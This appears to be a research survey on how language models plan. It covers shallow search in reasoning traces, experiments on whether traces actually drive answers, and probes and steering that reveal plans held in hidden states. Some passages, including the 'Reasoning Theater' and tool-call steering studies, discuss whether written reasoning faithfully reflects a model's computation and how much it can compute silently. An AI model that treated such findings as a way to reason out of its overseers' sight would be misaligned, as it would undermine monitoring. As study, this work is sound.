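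These scores are much lower than the same generation of models achieves on most planning tests, and they confirm that a model can be able to do every step and still fail to complete the whole task. The formula for horizon length also leads to this result. At 99% accuracy per step, a model's chance of a flawless run drops to 10% after 229 steps, so a model that nearly always knows what to do next can still score below 10%.

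A low score on *LongCoT* could equally come from a model that handles each step well but loses track of which steps it needs. The steps form a network instead of a simple list, so the model has to decide what to work out first, which results to keep and when to go back. *LongCoT* gives a single score for these decisions and the execution of the steps combined. To separate the two, one could follow the running-sum experiment by giving the model the correct order of steps for each problem, so that it only has to carry them out, and measuring how much the score rises.

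## Looking ahead in the written reasoning

When a solver doesn't know the right steps in advance, it has to search for them. It tries out possible actions, works out where each would lead, and compares the results before choosing. In the three-block problem, with C on A and B beside them on the table, only two first actions are possible. Listing what could follow each of them gives the top of a search tree:

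- Unstack C from A
  - Put down C
  - Stack C on B
  - Stack C back on A
- Pick up B
  - Put B back down
  - Stack B on C

Lookahead depth is the number of actions between the current state and the furthest state the solver examines, which is two here. Breadth is the number of first actions it compares, also two. Backtracking means abandoning a line of actions and returning to an earlier state to try another, such as giving up on "pick up B" and trying to unstack C instead.

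Searching more steps ahead takes much more computation. If every state allows three actions, there are 3² = 9 sequences of two actions but 3⁶ = 729 sequences of six, the length of the shortest plan for this problem.

Reasoning traces often contain phrases like "if I move here" and "wait, that fails", which sound like search and backtracking. Even if a trace does contain a search, that search may not determine the answer, because the model could write out a careful comparison of moves and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

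### Search trees from a board game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied both questions with four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess or Go, so models are less likely to have memorized good play. Psychologists had also modelled how people play it.

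The tournament had 27 entrants, a few of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Chen and colleagues excluded 13 entrants from the analysis, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their full reasoning traces are hidden. The other 14, including an updated R1, DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120B, supplied 9,696 traces.

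GPT-5 was told to turn each trace into a search tree containing only moves explicitly considered in the trace. As a check, a person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the hand-made ones in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. Those that differed were typically off by a single move.

The traces contain shallow searches. The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting each player's move separately, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. A typical trace therefore goes no further than the opponent's first reply. In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people playing the same game search four to six moves deep, with stronger players looking further ahead.

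The two figures come from different methods, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human figure is a statistical estimate based on the moves people chose, so it includes thinking they never put into words, while the other figure counts only what the models wrote.

Models with larger search trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues put depth and breadth into one regression, breadth predicted the win rate (*p* = 0.0025) and depth did not (*p* = 0.82). This is weak evidence that looking further ahead would be useless, because there were only 14 models, their depth and breadth tend to rise together, and few of them looked far enough ahead to test it.

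### Two rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues tested whether the search determines the move by comparing simple rules for choosing a move from a search tree. The rules differ in which board positions they rate, but they all rate a position the same way, by counting each player's unblocked lines of two, three and four pieces and giving some credit for pieces near the centre.

The "myopic" rule rates the board immediately after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper in the tree. The "full-tree" rule rates the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Suppose a trace considers three moves, with these invented ratings:

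| Candidate move | Rating right after the move | Ratings after the replies in the trace | Value under the full-tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 or 6 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | No replies written | 1 |

The myopic rule favours A. The full-tree rule favours B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −4. Each rule then converts the values *V* into probabilities by dividing exp(*V*ᵢ) for each move *i* by the sum of exp(*V*) over all the candidates. This gives A a probability of 87% under the myopic rule and B a probability of 73% under the full-tree rule.

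Chen and colleagues fitted the weights in the rating separately for each model and checked which rule better predicted its actual moves. The myopic rule predicted moves better for 13 of the 14 models, and the remaining model had too few usable traces to test. On turns where only one rule correctly predicted the model's move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the reverse for human players.

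A third rule mixes the other two, giving the replies a weight *γ* and the immediate rating a weight 1 − *γ*. The fitted *γ* was near zero for every model. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general rating, *γ* was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120B at medium effort. They call these values small, but 0.44 is large enough to lower A to 1.04 in the example and put B ahead at 2.56.

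The full-tree rule may also have a built-in disadvantage. An opponent's reply usually makes a position worse, so the rule tends to give lower scores to moves whose replies appear in the trace. If a model writes most about the move it is going to play, the rule will predict badly even if those replies influenced the choice. Chen and colleagues checked that their method can tell the two rules apart when one of them produced the moves, but that check doesn't cover a model that uses its lookahead in some other way, such as spotting a single dangerous threat.

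### Removing parts of the trace

A more direct test is to delete part of a trace and see whether the move changes. Chen and colleagues did this with three models. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to label each paragraph by its role and the moves it discussed. They then cut selected paragraphs, gave each model its shortened trace as if it had just written it, and made it answer immediately.

In every version they removed the closing statement of the decision, so that the model couldn't simply repeat it. That cut alone changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows what happened when they removed more:

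| Also removed | First model (%) | Second model (%) | Third model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Everything about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only the model's own candidate moves | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

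The written reasoning affects the move, since removing the passages about the chosen move often led the models to choose a different one. They still played the same move in about 40 to 68% of the turns where those passages were removed, perhaps because they relied on the opening paragraphs, which describe the board and its threats, or picked the move directly from the position.

Restoring the shallow paragraphs alone brought back nearly all the original moves. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but do not act on it.

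This goes beyond what the experiment shows. A paragraph that mentions only a candidate move may contain a verdict, such as "this square looks strong", that the model reached by looking ahead a few lines earlier. Restoring that paragraph gives the model the result of the lookahead without the steps that led to it. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to reread its lookahead when it answers, but the lookahead may still have shaped the verdict. A better test would cut the deeper paragraphs as soon as they appear and let the model continue reasoning from there.

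### Longer lines in Go

These models do not always search shallowly. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from traces on Go life-and-death problems, in which the player must find the one move that saves or captures a group of stones. The trees of Kimi K2.5, an open model, were about five levels deep, counting the verdict at the end of a line as a level, and at most two or three branches wide. This shape fits the problems, which have few plausible moves and long forced sequences.

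But the search hardly deepened on problems with longer solutions. The average solution grows from 2.8 moves in the easiest group to at least 6.6 in the hardest group tested, while the depth of Kimi's search trees stayed between 4.8 and 5.3 when it had to find the move by itself. Its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 4.4%.

Kimi and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better when they were given four moves to choose from. Kimi's accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 27.8% to 52.0%. Gemini solved 80% of the easiest problems with the four options and 19% of the hardest problems without them. Coming up with the right move to examine therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

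Bai and colleagues report that stronger models succeed by proposing the right move earlier and devoting more of their effort to it. This is partly true by construction, since a model that can already identify the right move will mention it early and write about it at length. Their finding that longer traces do not necessarily contain better searches is more informative.

### What can happen next and what can ever happen

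Looking ahead involves more than one kind of judgment. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight kinds of open-ended question and uses a program to check each answer. Some questions are about a single step, such as which actions are possible now, while others are about everything that could follow, such as whether a fact can ever become true. Nearly all the models tested scored below 65%.

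Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether these questions test one ability or several. They gave 1,040 questions, 130 of each kind, to open Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with at most 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, with longer reasoning, or with files to track their search.

The analysis borrows a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability *σ*(*θ* − *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The version that fitted best has two abilities, and the probability of a right answer is

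*σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) · *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂).

Multiplying the terms means strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a right answer is 18%. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 increases that chance only to about 20%.

One ability mainly concerns single steps: whether an action is possible, what it changes, and whether a given plan works. The other is judging what can be reached at all. In the Qwen3.5 family, the single-step ability improved greatly with model size and with longer reasoning, while the other barely changed with size and got slightly worse with longer reasoning.

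The second kind of judgment is harder because showing that a fact can never become true requires ruling out every sequence of actions, while checking whether an action is possible now only requires comparing its preconditions with the current state. Deciding whether a single fact can become true is equivalent to deciding whether a plan exists with that fact as its goal, which is PSPACE-complete in general.

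There is some statistical evidence for a second ability, but it is modest. Adding that ability to the analysis raised the share of held-out answers it predicted correctly from 84.7% to 86.1%. Raw scores on reachability also rise. With longer reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable facts, about twice the average Huang and colleagues report for those questions. The analysis attributes such gains to the single-step ability, which these questions also require.

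Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of what could be reached. In a separate test, the model could use notes from its earlier attempts:

| Question | Longer reasoning (%) | With the complete list (%) | With notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a fact ever become true? | 56.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| Which facts must become true in every plan? | 53.8 | 52.3 | 65.4 |
| Can an action ever become possible? | 6.9 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
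| Which actions are possible now? | 39.2 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| What does an action change? | 76.2 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Does a plan reach the goal? | 93.1 | 94.6 | 96.2 |

The list helped substantially with reachable facts, so the model could use the information even though it often failed to produce it. The list did not help with facts that every plan must pass through, but the notes added more than 11 points there. This weakens the claims that the missing list is the model's only obstacle and that general aids improve only the single-step questions.

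When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score on reachable facts dropped to 35.4%. Many of the programs described the problem incorrectly, as GPT-5-mini did with the length of Sokoban corridors. Whenever the program produced the correct list, the final answer was right.

Huang and colleagues did not test larger or proprietary models. Gemini 3.1 Pro does so much better than earlier models on whole planning problems that assuming it has the same weakness would be risky.

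### The case against reading traces as thinking

The Arizona State University group that built PlanBench now argues more broadly that people should not treat the text a model produces before its answer as a record of thought (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). The group presented its position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

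They accept that this text improves answers and may sometimes make sense as reasoning, but argue that nothing guarantees that it will make sense. Training like R1's rewards the final answer and ignores the content of the trace. Language models are also trained on a great deal of written human reasoning, so they would produce "aha" and "wait" whether or not anything corresponding happened inside them. A user who finds the trace convincing may trust a wrong answer.

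R1's traces are too long and ambiguous to check this rigorously, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used a problem where a program can check every word. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch and only on mazes, to find paths through a 30-by-30 grid.

A standard search algorithm called A\* found the path through each training maze. A\* keeps a list of squares to explore and always continues from the one with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records each square when A\* adds it to the list and again when A\* finishes with it.

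Some models learned from mazes with the correct trace and path. Others got "swapped" traces: the path was correct, but the trace came from a different maze. The table shows how often models trained on 500,000 examples found a valid path:

| Type of training maze | Training examples | Mazes without loops (%) | Cave-like mazes (%) | Randomly placed walls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Path only | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
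| Without loops | Correct trace and path | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped trace and correct path | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct trace and path | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped trace and correct path | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the models trained on correct ones. Models trained without any traces did far worse. On a smaller training set, mixing correct and swapped traces gave worse results than using either kind alone. The researchers infer that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than a meaningful one.

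Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not reliably make the traces more correct. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy on that type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty on unfamiliar problems. A model trained on mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls between the start and the goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit. On the type of maze it had trained on, however, trace length increased almost perfectly with difficulty (rank correlation 0.98).

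Valmeekam and colleagues also cite correct answers that followed invalid traces as evidence, but this part of their case is weaker. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, 97.7% of correct paths on such mazes came with a fully valid trace, even though a single wrong entry made a trace invalid. The share fell to 51.8% only on mazes that needed much longer searches than those in training.

### What else the text could be doing

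If irrelevant traces can help, the tokens must be useful for some reason other than their meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model learns to extend its own prompt with text that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not the text makes sense to a person. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compared this to mumbling to jog one's memory. The article also describes experiments in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning.

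*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position in between. It treats the trace as working memory that carries a real computation from one token to the next, but holds that the model may use the words differently than an English reader would. A trace could then be essential to the answer and still be misleading as an explanation of it.

The paragraph-removal experiment helps a little in choosing between these views. Cutting the longest discussion of a rejected move did almost no damage. If the text only gave the model more room to compute, that cut should have done about as much damage as cutting the discussion of the chosen move, so the content matters. But the passages about the chosen move also name it repeatedly, and repetition alone could make the model more likely to play it. Researchers could separate the effect of repetition from that of the argument by leaving the move's name in place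 and reversing the verdict on it.

### Longer search in the same model

Comparisons of different models cannot show that search improves play, because a better model may simply be better at both. The clearest evidence comes from gpt-oss-120B, which played in the four-in-a-row tournament at medium and high effort. At high effort, its traces contained larger search trees and it won more games. The model's parameters were the same at both settings, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement. The extra search may account for only part of it, since a longer trace also gives the model more chances to read the board correctly and notice threats.

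Written search can also be a poor use of computation. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on two puzzles. Some models learned from complete search records, including dead ends and backtracking. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts at test time. The researchers gave both kinds the same amount of computation.

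The backtracking models did better on Sudoku, but the independent attempts did better on CountDown, where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The CountDown model had copied the inefficient search in its training examples, including the mistakes. Leaving one step out of each written search made the model perform about as well as the independent attempts, which suggests that it could work out that step without writing it down.

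Reinforcement learning then consistently improved the backtracking models, which found strategies that were not in their examples. The models without backtracking became more accurate on a single attempt but gained less from multiple attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found in larger models. Written search may therefore be most useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning to improve.

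### From small models to large ones

Qin and colleagues' models had 17 and 38 million parameters, and the maze models had 380 million. R1 has more than 1,700 times as many as the maze models. The difference in training matters at least as much as the difference in size. The maze models learned to copy traces that someone else had chosen, while R1-Zero generated its own, and reinforcement learning strengthened the habits that led to right answers. R1-Zero also started from a base model that had already learned English and mathematics, so it could use the meaning of what it wrote.

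*Beyond Semantics* contains a test of whether that knowledge matters, although its authors draw little from it. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. They wrote the A\* traces in plain English and fine-tuned the model on 50,000 loop-free mazes:

| Training examples | Mazes like those in training (%) | Mazes with long corridors (%) | Cave-like mazes (%) | Randomly placed walls (%) |
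|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct trace and path | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped trace and correct path | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

For the larger model, which had already been trained on text, it mattered whether the trace was about the right maze. Correct traces beat swapped ones on every type of maze, by almost 23 points on the mazes with long corridors. Swapped traces were no better than no traces, except for half a point on the mazes with random walls. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, but they are the opposite in the most important respect.

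One experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, doesn't settle the question for R1, let alone for newer models. The maze experiments show that a trace can help without being meaningful. Kambhampati and colleagues do not claim that the traces of large reasoning models are meaningless, and the experiments do not show this.

All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results from small open models may not apply to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed much of the critical research and said of a recent mathematical proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". As evidence, he pointed to the published chain of thought, which was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

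## Plans held in hidden states

The searches that models write in their reasoning traces are mostly shallow, but a model may also do latent planning, which takes place in its internal activations and doesn't appear in its text.

### Why a prediction is not a plan

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. One trip through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Components called attention heads carry information from the hidden states of earlier tokens to later ones, so a goal encoded in the hidden states at one word could affect what the model writes many words later.

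Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to find out what a hidden state contains. They collect hidden states from many texts and label each one with what they want to detect, such as the word that ends the line. A simple probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), which turns the hidden state *h* into a probability for each label, and training sets *W* and *b*. If the probe predicts the labels well on new texts, the hidden states contain information about those labels.

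Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that using a probe to predict later output from a hidden state is too weak a test of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict from its hidden state at 4 that it will write 10 three numbers later. Yet the model only has to add two to the last number, and 10 plays no part in its choice of 6 or 8. Probes can also pick up information that a model never uses.

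Hanna and Ameisen therefore require an internal representation of the goal that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write the goal word, at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write the earlier words that prepare for the goal word.

The number sequence and the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" both fail the second condition. A model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. Backward planning resembles the first move in Sussman's anomaly, where putting C on the table makes sense only because of what has to happen later.

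Both conditions are about causes, so to test them researchers have to change the hidden states while the model is running and see what happens to the text.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended on "habit" much more often and changed the middle of the line to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

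Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, seems to do the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that translates hidden states into ordinary sentences. In a couplet from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the translation of the model's hidden state mentions "rabbit" before the model writes the word. By itself, such a translation is no better than a probe as evidence that the hidden state causes the later word.

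Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested for a very short plan. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

Auxiliary networks then split the models' activity into features, components that each respond to a single concept. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default.

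Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in a second task, in which the model has to write "is 1" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". This is evidence against the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and so chooses the article without planning, because "is 1" is hardly a stock phrase. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

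Couplets require a longer plan, and the results were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But it didn't adapt the words leading up to the new rhyme. With the boost still on, it was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line as from the line it had written under the boost. For the most part, these models start the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they are near the end.

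### The same models, a more positive reading

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that latent planning is universal, even in the smallest. They used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state. To turn lines that rhyme with "sick" into lines that rhyme with "pain", they computed

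*s* = 1.5 · (average *h* for "pain" lines − average *h* for "sick" lines)

and added *s* at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhyme.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. One model's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether such words set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the last word again. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance.

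The steering result is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in all the models, and changing the hidden state there is close to changing the word the model has read. A model that looks back for the rhyme only when it chooses the rhyming word would respond the same way.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by patching, which replaces a hidden state with the one from another text. They took pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied hidden states from one to the other, either at the last word or at the line break after it. The table shows how often the second line then took the other text's rhyme when they patched all the layers at once:

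| Model | Patched at the last word (%) | Patched at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Probes could predict the rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored there. In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The other models continued to rely on the last word. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B's 67% and the 7% of the next-highest of the 14 models is too large for the small sample to matter.

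Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't produce this kind of planning. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and an older Gemma model.

A model that ignored the rhyme until the last word would have failed their fill-in test, so a model that passed most likely planned a few words ahead. Planning over that distance is enough because the test removes only the last word, and a model can pass by writing "bathed in a golden" just before "light". Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of this short-range planning. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific rhyme word was active slightly early in their larger models and prompted whole phrases such as "in the night".

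### When the answer becomes readable

Rhymes show how far ahead a model chooses its words. To study how models plan toward an answer, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict the answer from each point in a reasoning trace. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the test tasks with GRPO. The 12 tasks ranged from common-sense questions to puzzles that need many steps.

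In one puzzle, Parity, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The table gives the probability the probe assigned to the right answer as the model worked through the last few digits, where 0.5 is a guess:

| Digits left to count | Purpose-trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | – |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

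The prompt contains the whole sequence, so a model that looked even one digit ahead could know the answer before the last count. Neither model showed any sign of knowing it that early. In another puzzle, the task was to decide whether two points lie on the same loop, and probes could read the answer only after the trace had followed a complete path or loop. A probe can miss information that is present, but the models also did little better than chance on both puzzles when they had to answer without a trace.

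On common-sense and knowledge questions, the probe could often roughly guess the answer from the first few tokens. Its guesses were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when told to skip its reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a vague impression rather than the result of a finished plan. They could still use the probe to skip the reasoning trace when it was very confident after five tokens. This rule skipped the trace on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the Parity problems, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

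Larger reasoning models show the same split. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes, which predicted a model's answer from its hidden states, with a second language model that read only the trace. The paper tested the updated R1 and gpt-oss-120B on MMLU, a set of fairly easy knowledge questions, and on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, the probes could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On GPQA, both methods started near chance and improved gradually. For R1, they improved at almost exactly the same rate, while for gpt-oss-120B the probes were somewhat further ahead of the second model.

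When a model has an answer early, it may simply have recalled it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a reasoning model's decision whether to call a tool, which is closer to planning. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning tokens. Steering the hidden states reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning trace then often contained a justification for the new choice. This is causal evidence that a model can lean strongly towards an action before writing about it, but it concerns one action rather than a sequence.

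A probe that seems to detect the final answer may also be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles in which the model names several candidates before choosing one. They trained two probes on hidden states from just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe correctly predicted the next name 96.6% of the time. The other correctly predicted the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing.

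This means that a probe's success just before the end of a trace is poor evidence of foresight. It doesn't account for the early answers on easy questions, though. When Han and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, the final answer was far easier to read than the next candidate.

### Finding a path without writing it

A task can reveal a hidden plan without probes if solving it requires looking ahead and the model has to answer at once. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses such a task, built from star-shaped graphs. For example, three branches might leave a central point S: A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I. The model sees a list of the connections and has to name the first point on the way from S to F.

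All three branches look alike from S, so the model has to trace the route. Traced backwards, the route goes from F to E to D to S, so the answer is D. The researchers count this as three steps. Longer branches need more steps, but each step is the same operation.

They trained most of the models on graphs of a single depth and showed them only the correct first point. A model counted as succeeding at a depth if it did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so the depths below don't imply high accuracy:

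| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

The larger models handled many more branches than the small transformer, but not much more depth. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its limit after training might be higher than seven.

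The main difficulty is discovering the method. During training, a model first learns to name any point next to S, which is no better than guessing. It then either finds the full method or memorizes the training graphs. A partial method doesn't improve accuracy, because a model that traces only four of six steps still has to guess. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five steps could solve some problems with up to eight.

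A curriculum removes much of this difficulty. In an earlier experiment by Saparov and colleagues (2025), small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems learned to solve problems of 15 or more steps almost perfectly in a single forward pass. They could learn to solve the shallow problems first and then repeat the same operation more times for the deep ones. Their architecture therefore allows much deeper latent planning than GPT-5.4 showed.

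Writing out the steps also removes it. Models taught to trace the path backwards in text solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

Training on a single depth is artificial, since ordinary training data contain problems of many lengths and should act as a rough curriculum. GPT-5.4's result is therefore the most informative about models in use, because it reflects the model's ordinary training. Given only instructions, GPT-5.4 managed one more step than GPT-4o.

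### How much models can plan silently

Models are improving at a related skill, combining facts without writing out the steps. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but write only "radon". Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of such two-step questions and 7% of three-step ones, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%. These questions require less than planning does, because they fix the order of the steps.

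Current models seem able to prepare a word or short phrase in advance, and to repeat one simple operation roughly five to seven times before answering. That is very little for a planning problem, since even Sussman's anomaly takes six actions, and finding them involves more than repeating one operation. The plans of hundreds of steps that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produce almost certainly depend on writing out intermediate steps. However, the limit applies to each forward pass, and a reasoning model runs a new pass for every token, so it can do a little unwritten computation at each point in a long trace.

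Different architectures might also raise the limit. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares ordinary models with models built to reason in their hidden states. On graph problems, only the models built for hidden reasoning represented the intermediate steps of a search. Models that answered directly relied heavily on shortcuts, such as the number of connections leading to each candidate.

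The evidence for these limits is uneven across models. The rhyme interventions cover Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The probes of R1 and gpt-oss-120B used multiple-choice questions, and the only evidence on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro is their scores on tasks without written reasoning. None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Reinforcement learning may also teach models to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words, even when the model would have chosen badly. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so a poor choice can lower its reward. The 7-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained with GRPO is weak evidence against such an effect on planning, since its answer to Parity could not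 be read from its hidden states until the last digit. But that model was free to write out its count, so it had little need to plan without writing.

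## Planning while acting

A planner can write a whole plan before acting, or it can act, look at the result and then decide what to do next. Blocksworld tests usually ask for a whole plan, since the prompt lists every block. Someone booking a trip or repairing a program mostly decides each step after seeing the result of the last, because they only discover which hotels are full or what code is broken as they work.

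*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses the textbook definition of an agent as a system that chooses its next action based on its past actions and observations in its environment. A model that reasons for an hour and then prints a plan is not an agent in this sense, because it doesn't interact with the environment while it reasons. The paper also distinguishes actions that inspect the environment, such as asking which blocks are clear, from actions that change it, such as moving a block.

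Inspection matters most under partial observation, when the planner doesn't know all the relevant facts at the start. In one of the tests built for *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without a map. If it tries to go through a door that isn't there, the simulator rejects the move and the agent has to replan from its current position. A cautious agent plans only as far as it has seen, while a bold one guesses the rest of the layout and plans all the way to the coin.

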